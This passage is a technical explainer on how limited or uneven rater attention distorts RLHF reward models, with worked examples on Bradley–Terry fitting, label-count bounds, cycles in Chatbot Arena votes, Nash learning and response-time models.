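For example, suppose the close pair is two polite emails, one slightly clearer than the other, with Δ = 0.2 and β = 1. The hidden pair is two medical answers, one with a wrong dose, with Δ = 2 and β = 0.1. Neither pair has a default. The log odds are 0.2 for both pairs, so 55% of raters choose the clearer email and the same share choose the safer medical answer.

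A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes gives both pairs a score gap of 0.2. This is correct for the emails and ten times too small for the medical answers. In each pair, 45% of raters choose the worse output. Averaged over all labels, the loss from these mistakes is 0.09 per label for the emails and 0.9 for the medical answers.

If the raters gave the medical answers enough attention to raise β to 1, 88% of them would choose the safer one. The formula sets no upper limit on β, so even closer attention would make raters more accurate on the emails too. But they would need a β of 10 to reach 88% on the emails, and the benefit of choosing correctly would still be only 0.2.

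A near-even vote can also arise when raters respond to a gap between the answers but their default cancels it. In the hidden-error example at κ = 0.35, β is about 2.86, and the default towards the fluent answer, which reflects raters' prior trust in fluent answers, is about 2.92. When the fluent answer is flawed, these almost cancel, and that answer gets 52% of the votes.

### A label can be unpredictable and uninformative

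Labels can be unpredictable without carrying much information, like guesses about a coin toss. A label's entropy includes both uncertainty about which output is better and the rater's own randomness.

Suppose that a developer knows that one of two medical answers is better by 2 but does not know which one. Before seeing a vote, the developer considers A and B equally likely to win it, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit whatever the value of β. The mutual information between the label and the gap, however, depends heavily on β:

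| Attention multiplier (β) | Votes for the better answer | Entropy of a label | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

At β = 0, each rater is like the caller who never looks at the coin.

Xing gives an approximation for low attention. When β is small,

I(Δ; label) ≈ ½ σ(η)[1 − σ(η)] β² Var(Δ),

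where σ is the logistic function, I is in nats, and Var(Δ) is the variance of the gap under the developer's prior beliefs. The square comes from two steps. A change in the gap moves the probability of choosing A by an amount proportional to β, and the information in a small shift of probability is proportional to the square of the shift. Halving β therefore cuts the information to a quarter.

In the example, the gap is either 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. With β = 0.1 and no default, the formula gives 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, as in the table. At β = 1 it gives 0.72 bits instead of the correct 0.47, because the formula is accurate only when β is small.

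A strong default reduces the information further. The factor σ(η)[1 − σ(η)] is 0.25 when η is 0 and about 0.045 when η is 3, so a rater who starts out leaning that strongly towards one answer provides less than a fifth as much information as a neutral rater with the same small β.

If the developer instead knows that one of the two emails is better by 0.2, but not which one, a label with β = 1 carries only 0.007 bits about which is better, the same as a label on the medical answers.

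### Estimating the size of the gap

A developer may also want to know how much better one output is. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down such a quantity. For one label, it is the squared rate at which q changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the label. The rate is βq(1 − q) and the variance is q(1 − q), which gives

Fisher information about Δ = β²q(1 − q).

If the developer knows β and η, the standard error of a good estimate from n labels is about 1/√(nI), where I is the Fisher information per label. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.2 for the emails and 2 for the medical answers, which equals the true gap in each case. To estimate the medical gap to within 0.2, the developer would need about 10,000 labels.

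In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, β is always 1, so a label is most informative about the gap when the vote is even. Some methods for choosing comparisons therefore ask raters about the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to even. Under limited attention, such a method may select pairs that raters cannot judge. A label from a pair with an 88% vote and β = 1 has about 42 times as much Fisher information about the gap as one from a pair with a 55% vote and β = 0.1.

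However, more attention does not always help in estimating how much better one item is than another. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) use the same formula with a known β for each rater and find that asking a less reliable rater can be more informative. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the better item, however small the gap in value, so the labels reveal the order of the items but not the size of the gap. A rater who sometimes confuses items of similar value gives some evidence of how similar they are.

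The Fisher information has the same property. For a gap of 2, it peaks at a β of about 1.2. At β = 5 it is lower than at β = 0.1, because almost every vote goes the same way. The information grows quadratically with attention only while βΔ is small. But a higher β always helps with finding the better output.

### How many labels does it take to find the better output?

Suppose a developer knows the size of the gap, δ, but not its sign, and wants to determine the sign from n labels. The developer also knows β, and there is no default. Xing derives a minimum for n.

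If A is better, each rater chooses it with probability q = σ(βδ). If B is better, that probability is 1 − q. A vote for A therefore shifts the log odds of the two hypotheses by βδ towards "A is better", and a vote for B shifts them back by the same amount. When A really is better, the average shift per label is

D = (2q − 1)βδ = βδ tanh(βδ/2).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and tanh(x) is close to x when x is small. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can distinguish two hypotheses from data. For n independent labels, the total divergence is nD.

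Now suppose that the developer wants an error rate of at most α, whichever output is better. The procedure must declare A the winner with a probability of at least 1 − α when A is better, and at most α when B is better. These probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2α. A result called Pinsker's inequality limits the difference to √(nD/2). Combining the two conditions gives

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ tanh(βδ/2)].

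For a 5% error rate, the numerator is 1.62. Both the emails and the medical answers have βδ = 0.2, so the denominator is about 0.0199 and the developer needs at least 82 labels. If β rises to 1 for the medical answers, βδ becomes 2 and the minimum falls to 2 labels. When βδ is small, the minimum is approximately 4(1 − 2α)²/(βδ)², so halving attention roughly quadruples the minimum.

These numbers are minimums, and the developer will need more labels in practice. If raters are independent and all have the same β, a majority vote is the best way to combine a fixed number of labels. At 55% accuracy per rater, a majority vote needs about 270 labels to keep its error rate at or below 5%. At 88%, three labels are enough, with an error rate of 3.9%.

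| | Emails | Medical answers | Medical answers with more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap (Δ) | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention multiplier (β) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Votes for the better output | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| Minimum from Xing's bound | 82 | 82 | 2 |
| Labels a majority vote needs | about 270 | about 270 | 3 |

The bound is less useful when a developer wants to be very sure. If each vote is correct 55% of the time, the bound never exceeds 101 labels, however small the permitted error, but a majority vote needs roughly 950 to reduce its error rate to 0.1%. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) studies how many samples are both necessary and sufficient. If both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the number grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate. For moderate error rates, it is roughly the initial uncertainty divided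 by the information in each sample. Here, 1 bit divided by 0.0072 bits gives about 140 labels, which is the right order of magnitude.

At the seven minutes per comparison that CH-Wang and colleagues measured for long answers, 270 labels would take about 31 hours. Three raters could each spend ten hours on the medical answers in about the same total time. If each needed only an hour to raise β to 1, the developer would save 90% of the rater time. An hour may not be enough, but careful rating would take less time than repeated labeling as long as each rater needed less than about ten hours.

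### Total information limits learning

A reward model has to learn about many outputs at once, often from only one label per pair. Xing's general theorem covers this case. Suppose that the true reward function is one of M equally likely candidates. For each label t, let d_t be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of any two candidates. Then, whatever method the developer uses,

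probability of choosing the wrong candidate ≥ 1 − (Σd_t + ln 2)/ln M.

The initial uncertainty is ln M, and Σd_t limits how much the labels can reduce it. Xing calls this total "attended information". When the gaps that raters can detect are small, each d_t is proportional to β², so a thousand labels with β = 0.1 contribute about as much as ten with β = 1.

For example, suppose a developer is choosing among 1,024 candidate reward functions using comparisons whose gaps all lie between −2 and 2. With β = 0.1, the developer needs at least 296 labels to choose the right candidate 95% of the time. With β = 0.05, the minimum is 1,180.

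Buying more labels therefore works in principle as long as β is above zero (at zero, extra labels add nothing), but it becomes very expensive as β falls. If the developer knows only that β is positive, no number of labels chosen in advance can guarantee a given error rate, because β might be too small for that number to be enough.

The theorem also applies when a developer uses earlier labels to decide what to ask next. This can avoid collecting more labels on questions that are already settled. Earlier labels can also help the developer decide when to stop. If 55% of raters favor one output, stopping as soon as either output leads by 15 votes takes about 136 labels on average instead of 270, with a similar error rate. But neither method makes a wrong dose easier for raters to notice.

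Selection can help more if the developer finds an easier comparison that tests the same distinction. Raters who miss a wrong dose when comparing two long answers may notice it when comparing two short answers that differ only in the dose. The short pair then has a higher β, although the reward model must still generalize to long answers.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a related limit that more data cannot remove. In Cao's model, a person has an intention, forms a judgment about it and expresses the judgment as feedback. Each stage can transmit only limited information, and an AI system must choose an action based on the feedback. If there are 16 equally likely intentions, each requiring a different action, and the feedback carries at most 1 bit, the system will choose wrongly at least half the time. Training on more people's feedback can teach the system to interpret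 such feedback better, but it adds no information about what this person wants. The limit is less strict in Xing's model because many raters judge the same fixed gap, so the information in their labels can accumulate.

### What the bounds assume

Fosgerau and colleagues showed that other information costs lead to choice curves that aren't logistic. The information in a label still grows with the square of β when attention is low, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. The figure of 82 labels, however, depends on the logistic curve.

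The requirement to know β is harder to meet. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model effectively set β to 1 everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common refinement that gives each rater a single reliability value for all contexts. A single value can't represent a rater who judges limericks well but misses wrong drug doses.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from label to label. An AI judge estimates how likely it is that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as fixing on a patient's first diagnosis, and the higher the estimate, the lower the β. In tests on simulated labels, most of which favored the biased answer, models trained this way chose unbiased answers more often. But Horter and colleagues tuned the method on examples with known correct answers, so the information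 about which labels to trust came partly from outside the labels. When β is unknown, the labels alone reveal only the product βΔ.

The calculations also assume that raters make independent mistakes. Suppose shared habits or instructions make their votes on the same pair correlate at 0.01. The share of correct votes then varies across pairs around its 55% average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If this variation follows a bell curve, the share falls below 50% for about 16% of pairs, and adding more similar raters won't correct the majority on those pairs.

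A default that the developer doesn't know about can be even worse. When β is 0.1, the medical gap adds only 0.2 to the log odds in favor of the safer answer. If the unsafe answer has a slightly more polished format, which adds 0.3 in its favor, the safer answer gets 47.5% of the votes, and collecting more labels makes the developer more confident that the unsafe answer is better. When β is 1, the format would have to add more than 2 to give the unsafe answer a majority.

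## What does a reward model learn when attention is uneven?

A reward model gives each output one score, and that score has to fit every comparison in which the output appears. If raters look closely at some pairs and barely at others, the attention multiplier β differs from pair to pair. The distortion in one pair can then spread to the scores of outputs in other pairs.

### Equal attention changes only the scale

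Suppose three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If β is 0.5 for every pair and there is no default, the log odds are 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. A reward model can reproduce all three exactly with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, which are half the deliberative rewards.

The smaller scale matters in the last stage of training. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) sets out the usual objective, in which the developer maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the developer can undo it by halving the weight on the penalty.

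### The cycle test

Xing gives a test for whether any scores can reproduce the raters' log odds exactly. A cycle starts at one output and moves from pair to pair until it returns to that output. Scores that fit exactly exist if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle, with the sign changed whenever the cycle crosses a pair in the opposite direction. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

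The total must be zero because differences between scores cancel around a cycle:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

If the log odds around every cycle sum to zero, that is also enough to guarantee that some set of scores fits them. To construct the scores, we can give C a score of zero and give every other output the sum of the log odds along any route from it to C. The choice of route doesn't matter, because if two routes had different sums, going out along one and back along the other would make a cycle with a nonzero total.

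Now suppose the difference between the best and worst answers is so obvious that β is 1 for A against C, while it remains 0.5 for the other two pairs. The log odds for A over C become 2, and the log odds around the cycle sum to −1. Raters prefer A to B in 62% of votes and B to C in 62%. From those two rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will prefer A to C in 73% of votes, but they do so in 88%. No set of scores fits all three pairs.

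With three outputs and no default, the cycle sums to zero only if

β_AC = (β_AB Δ_AB + β_BC Δ_BC)/(Δ_AB + Δ_BC),

so the attention multiplier for A and C has to be an average of the other two, weighted by the reward gaps. The effort of comparing A with C depends on what those two texts contain, and there is no reason for it to match this average. Uneven attention therefore nearly always breaks the condition by some amount.

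The cycle test needs comparisons that form a cycle. A dataset with only two outputs for each prompt has no cycles, so a separate pair of scores for each prompt can match any votes. Uneven attention can still distort a reward model trained on such data, because the model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, but the cycle test cannot detect this distortion.

### A consistent taste for a format passes the test

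Suppose raters like bulleted lists, and a list adds 0.3 to the log odds of any answer that has one. Of the three answers, only B has a list, and β is 0.1 throughout. The log odds are 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for A over B, 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 for B over C, and 0.2 for A over C. They sum to −0.2 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0 around the cycle.

Scores of 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C fit these votes perfectly, but they rank B first even though A is the best answer. A perfect fit is possible whenever the default is a difference between two fixed amounts, one for each output. Each output's score is then β times its deliberative reward plus the bonus for its format. A developer who ran the cycle test on these votes would not detect the error in the ranking.

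A bias towards whichever answer appears first can fail the test, because it depends on an answer's position on the screen rather than its content. If raters always see A before B, B before C, and C before A, the bias favours the first answer in every pair and so adds up around the cycle. Showing each pair in both orders equally often largely removes this effect.

### What the fitted scores represent

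Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model even when the cycles do not sum to zero. The fitted scores then give the wrong win rates for individual pairs, but Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that they still reproduce each output's average win rate against the outputs it is compared with in the data.

Xing describes the same compromise in terms of log odds. When votes are fairly close to even, the fitted scores are approximately those that minimize

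Σ ρ_ij [ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j)]²,

where ℓ_ij is the log odds of preferring output i to output j, and ρ_ij is the share of all comparisons spent on that pair. This is a weighted least-squares projection. Among all the log odds that some set of scores could produce, it picks the ones closest to the raters' own, and pairs that raters compare more often count for more.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, for any split of the votes, training minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between actual and predicted votes, again weighted by how often each pair appears. Near an even split, this divergence is about one eighth of the squared error in the log odds, which gives the least-squares formula.

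Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They altered a set of preferences so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the projection the same. The learned scores approached this projection for both the original and the altered preferences as the number of comparisons grew to 131,072. But the predicted vote shares were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered preferences, compared with 2.8 for the originals. More data brings the scores closer to the projection, but the projection may be a poor description of what raters prefer.

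### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

The compromise can put outputs in the wrong order even when a majority of raters is right about each pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C again have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there is no default, and raters compare each pair equally often. For a small positive ε, the log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. These come from attention multipliers of ε, ε/2 and 5ε, respectively.

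Raters might behave this way if A were a technical answer whose merits take effort to appreciate, while B and C were simple answers with an obvious difference between them.

Going round from A to B to C and back gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly. To find the best compromise, set C's score to zero and call the other two scores x and y. The sum to minimize is

(ε − x + y)² + (ε − x)² + (5ε − y)².

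Setting its derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives

2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε,

and therefore x = 8ε/3 for A and y = 10ε/3 for B. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and most raters prefer it.

With ε = 0.4, the least-squares formula gives scores of about 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B. The approximation is rough at this size, and solving the Bradley–Terry equations exactly gives 0.98 and 1.11, in the same order. The vote shares are:

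| Pair | Attention multiplier (β) | Votes for the better output | Votes the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The win rates explain the reversal. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, or 64% overall. The fitted scores have to reproduce these averages, so B gets credit for winning a comparison that raters find easy. Collecting more votes in the same proportions does not change the result.

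*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar case with two groups of two responses each. In comparisons between the groups, the log odds favor one group on average, but that group gets the lower mean fitted reward.

### The ranking depends on which pairs raters compare

With the same raters and answers, changing the mix of comparisons can correct the ranking in the three-item example or leave it wrong. If raters spend more than about 42% of their comparisons on A and B and split the rest evenly, A ranks first at ε = 0.4. If they compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the comparisons no longer form a cycle, and A, B and C score 2.4, 2 and 0, which is the right order. But if they compare A and B only with C, A scores 0.4 and B scores 2, so B wrongly ranks above A.

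Munos and colleagues prove that whenever no scores fit the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often each output appears in the data. When developers train in rounds, the improved policy produces different outputs, so raters compare a different mix. A reward model from one round may therefore differ from the next even if people's preferences have stayed the same.

An analyst can avoid some of this dependence by defining the target score differently. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines it as a least-squares projection that gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how often people compared it. This score still ranks B first in the three-item example because Xing's pairs already have equal weights.

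Pukdee and colleagues identify two features of a dataset that make a ranking easier to learn. One is the margin, or the size of the score gaps. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons cover the differences that matter when the developer uses the reward model. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Two datasets that emphasize safety had large margins but low connectivity to the test data, and their models were right 74% and 75% of the time. A third dataset, SHP, had smaller margins but far higher connectivity, and its model was right 78% of the time. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82%.

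In their synthetic tests, however, better connectivity did not help when margins were too small, as they are when raters vote on differences they barely notice. Using pairs that differ only in the hidden detail, such as a wrong dose, can raise the margin.

Pukdee and colleagues warn, however, that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when someone wrote the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. The model is sure to fit if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources, and editing violates this condition. A developer may therefore have to weigh evaluators' closer attention to edited pairs against a poorer fit.

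### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 battles between 64 models on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the battles, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, and its pairs form 43 independent cycles.

The test statistic is the cyclic share. To compute it, Xing fitted scores to the log odds by weighted least squares, then divided the squared errors by the squared log odds, weighting both by the number of votes. A share of zero means the scores fit the log odds perfectly. In the three-item example, the share is 31%.

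Chance alone makes the cyclic share positive, because vote counts fluctuate. Xing therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size from it. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only one in twenty. In the real votes it was 4.2% (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave a similar p-value, 0.007.

A single score per model does not fit the Arena votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Replacing the actual vote shares with those implied by the best-fitting scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that Xing's one-eighth approximation predicts. About 0.0013 bits of that loss remain after allowing for sampling noise. The three-item example loses about 0.06 bits at ε = 0.4, some 18 times the Arena loss before the noise allowance. The Arena result gives no sign of reversals as severe as the one in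 that example.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting a tie as half a win for each side weakens it to p = 0.06 on the same pairs, and it loses significance entirely when pairs with fewer votes are included. Xing suggests that uninformative votes are diluting the effect. But *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Arena's leaderboard treated ties similarly, counting each as both a win and a loss. The minimum number of decisive votes matters less, with p = 0.046 at 50 votes per pair and 0.008 at 200.

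If attention causes the cycles, they should be more common where answers are harder to judge. Xing found a cyclic share of 8.1% for coding prompts, against 4.5% expected from noise, and 4.1% against 2.9% for creative prompts. Mathematical prompts showed no excess. Xing takes this ranking as support for the attention explanation, since code takes effort to evaluate, but the evidence for the coding excess is weak (p = 0.088). The mathematical result fits the explanation less well, because mathematical answers can also be hard to check.

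### Other sources of cycles

In the Arena data, the items are models rather than single answers, so each vote share averages over many prompts and voters. This averaging can create cycles even if every voter pays full attention.

Suppose half of the prompts are coding tasks, on which models A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are small talk, on which they are equally good. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly on every prompt. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts from these figures that A will beat C in 83% of votes, but the true share is 74%.

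Pooling raters can even produce a cycle of majorities, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Pásztor and colleagues give the standard example, in which a third of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, even though every rater is consistent. The fitted scores put A first if the dataset leaves out comparisons of A with C, and B first if it leaves out comparisons of A with B.

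Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that majorities form a cycle only when the cyclic part of the log odds outweighs the part that scores can represent. A nonzero cycle sum is therefore not enough to produce one. In the three-item example, all the majorities agree with one ranking. On another Arena dataset, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that majorities preferred GPT-4 to every other selected model, although the models did not form a complete ordering.

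### Votes between similar models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific prediction in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They gave each kind of model pair its own multiplier, which plays the same role as β, and set the multiplier for unrelated models to 1. If the multiplier varies because attention does, one might expect it to be low for near-copies, since they are hard to tell apart.

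The result was the opposite. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 pointed in the same direction.

Bakshi and colleagues suggest that two near-copies share most of their features, so voters decide based on the few details that differ. In the 2025 votes, pairs with more similar wording had higher multipliers, and similarity of meaning mattered less. The effect remained after sorting the prompts into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score per topic, so pooling across broad topics probably doesn't explain it. Differences between individual prompts and voters could still contribute.

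Ties complicate the comparison because some voters who called a tie may have missed a real difference, and dropping ties removes their votes. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, but remained above 1.

These results support the idea that the multiplier varies between pairs, and the cycle argument depends only on this variation. They count against the assumption that the differences evaluators miss are those between similar outputs.

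The effect on model rankings is small. Correcting for family relationships moved the average model by 2.2 points on the Arena scale and the most affected model by 8, and no two related models switched order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the distorted pairs had little influence. Bakshi and colleagues caution that the size of the problem remains unknown for reward models, because they score individual answers to a prompt. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, pairs written by the same policy had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not appear in the training portion on its own.

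### What general preference models repair

A general preference model takes a prompt and two outputs and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, so it can represent any pattern of votes, including cycles. Because it doesn't score outputs individually, there is no highest-scoring output to aim for, and Munos and colleagues propose a game instead. In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer looks for the game's Nash equilibrium, a policy whose answers no other policy can beat on average. During training, the policy generates one answer, a blend of the current and original policies generates another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward.

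Nash learning fixes the problem in the three-item example. Its general preference model learns that A beats B and beats C, each time with 60% of the vote. Without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, the equilibrium is always to answer A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that Nash learning settles on a single output exactly when a majority prefers that output to each of the others. A policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores also settles on one output, but it may be a different one.

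In Xing's formula, uneven attention never turns a majority against the better output as long as β is positive and there is no default. With enough labels, Nash learning would then find the best output, however much attention varied.

A reward model does not correct for the defaults raters fall back on when they pay little attention. If 74% of raters vote for a fluent answer because they miss its error, the model correctly predicts that 74% of people will choose it, and the policy learns to write similar answers. Xing notes that a model of this kind estimates the preferences raters express, while the deliberative reward behind them remains unknown. The model also does not measure how much a choice matters. A 55% vote between two emails has the same effect on the policy as a 55% vote between a safe and a dangerous medical answer, and that effect is small when the developer penalizes changes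 to the original model.

Pairwise comparisons can mislead even when every judgment is correct. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by their performance, gives an example in which one policy scores 1 in 70% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while another reliably scores 0.85. The erratic policy has a lower average but wins 70% of their comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it first, and more data make that ranking more certain. A general preference model would favor it too.

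When majorities form a cycle, Nash learning trains a policy that chooses among the answers at random. In the example with three equal groups of raters, it gives each answer a third of the time. Munos and colleagues consider this a better reflection of diverse preferences than always giving the same answer. That is reasonable if the groups want different things, but if the cycle comes from defaults, the policy will sometimes give an answer that every rater would reject after a closer look.

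Liu and colleagues prove that when at least three raters draw their rankings at random from a standard model of choice, majority cycles become almost certain as the number of outputs grows. Whether real raters produce cycles as often depends on how much they agree.

General preference models have shown modest measured gains. On a summarization task, an AI judge preferred the best version of Munos and colleagues' method to ordinary RLHF in about 60% of pairs, though they caution that this does not establish which method is better. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that an earlier general preference model cannot always represent an output that beats every member of a cycle. Adding an ordinary score to the cyclic part raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23% with a small language model. On the Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that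 flexible models without information about model families improved predictions by at most about 0.02% on new votes, and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry scores on pairs of models they had not seen.

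## Can hidden difficulty be told apart from indifference?

A general preference model can learn exactly how raters vote, but a 55% vote may come from two nearly equal outputs or from a large difference that is hard to see. A developer can't tell these cases apart from labels alone and needs other evidence. The easiest to collect is the time a rater takes to answer, which many labeling platforms already record.

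### Every vote has many explanations

In Xing's formula, the log odds of preferring A to B are ℓ = η + βΔ. Suppose a developer has so many labels that the log odds for every pair are known exactly. Now pick any rewards at all for the outputs and any attention multipliers that aren't negative. For each pair, set the default to

η = ℓ − βΔ.

Putting this default back into the formula gives η + βΔ = ℓ, which is what the developer observed. This works for every pair at once, so any set of rewards fits the votes perfectly, including one that ranks the outputs in reverse. The table shows four explanations of the same 55% vote for output A (log odds of 0.2).

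| Explanation | Reward gap (Δ) | Attention multiplier (β) | Default (η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and raters see it easily | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but raters barely notice | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The outputs are equal, but A has a nicer format | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A is much worse, but raters lean strongly towards it | −2 | 1 | 2.2 |

A developer could rule out the last two explanations by assuming that raters have no defaults. Xing shows that even then, the votes determine only the order of the outputs. For any rewards that agree with the majorities, setting each pair's multiplier to β = ℓ/Δ reproduces the votes. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 fit the votes perfectly, and so do 100, 2 and 1. An exactly even split fits two equal outputs with any amount of attention, or any reward gap with β = 0.

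### Why more labels do not settle it

When there is no default, labels measure the product βΔ without revealing either factor. Similarly, a rectangle with an area of 20 square meters could be 5 meters by 4 or 10 meters by 2, and measuring the area more precisely would not reveal its width.

Xing expresses this with a Fisher information matrix, which extends Fisher information to several unknowns. If the developer knows the default but neither Δ nor β, the matrix for one label is q(1 − q) times the matrix with rows (β², βΔ) and (βΔ, Δ²), where q is the probability of choosing A. The second row is the first multiplied by Δ/β, so the matrix has rank one and the label carries information about only one combination of the two unknowns. A thousand labels on the same pair multiply every entry by a thousand, but the rows remain proportional.

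If 88% of raters reject a wrong dose in short answers and 55% reject it in long ones, the raters may have missed the error in the long answers, or they may have cared less about it there. A larger reward model can match the votes more closely, and it may learn from other comparisons in which a wrong dose is easy to see. But we can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, because both imply the same votes.

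A prior belief about the rewards doesn't help either. Suppose a developer thinks a pair is equally likely to be close (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) or hidden (Δ = 2, β = 0.1). Both possibilities give every vote the same probability, so after a million votes the developer should still consider them equally likely. Similarly, a developer who started out 90% sure that the pair was close should still be 90% sure.

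Economists face a similar problem when people choose inconsistently. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of someone whose attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and who chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, yet the ticket has the higher average utility, because they favor it by a wide margin on some of the occasions they choose it. An observer can't infer these margins from how often the person chooses each option, but might be able to infer them from how quickly the person chooses.

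### The drift-diffusion model

People usually answer easy questions faster than hard ones, even when they only have to say which of two numbers is larger. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favors one option.

We can model a rater as keeping a running tally that starts at zero. Evidence for A pushes the tally up and evidence for B pushes it down. The tally wobbles at random, but on average it moves at a steady rate μ, called the drift. The rater chooses A when the tally reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches one at −a. A more cautious rater has a larger a, and so takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

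*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

log odds of choosing A = 2aμ

mean decision time = (a/μ) tanh(aμ), or a² when μ = 0.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2aμ. The second adds a prediction about time. With a barrier of 1, the two formulas give:

| Drift (μ) | Votes for the better output | Mean decision time |
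|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Response times are most useful when votes are lopsided. It takes hundreds of votes to distinguish a 98% vote from a 99.8% vote, but the mean time falls by almost a third between them. Between an even split and a 55% vote, the mean time falls by only 0.3%, so response times add very little information about the drift when preference signals are weak, even if the model is exactly right.

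### Inferring preferences from choices and times

Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors found a way to use response times without assuming a particular distribution for the noise in people's judgments. They assume that each time a person compares A with B, the person perceives a difference in value, v, which varies around its true average. The person chooses A if v is positive and B if it is negative, and decides faster the further v is from zero.

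Their theorem gives a simple test. If at least as many judgments have gone to A as to B by every possible deadline, then A has at least as high an average value. To see why, consider the judgments that people make before some deadline. These are the ones with a perceived difference larger than some amount s, in either direction. The test therefore requires that, for every s,

P(v > s) ≥ P(v < −s).

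The average of v is the sum of these differences in probability over all positive values of s (strictly, an integral), so it cannot be negative.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 judgments favor A, but 25 of the fastest 40 favor B. The test fails at that deadline because the strongest perceived differences mostly favor B, so the overall majority does not establish that A has the higher average value.

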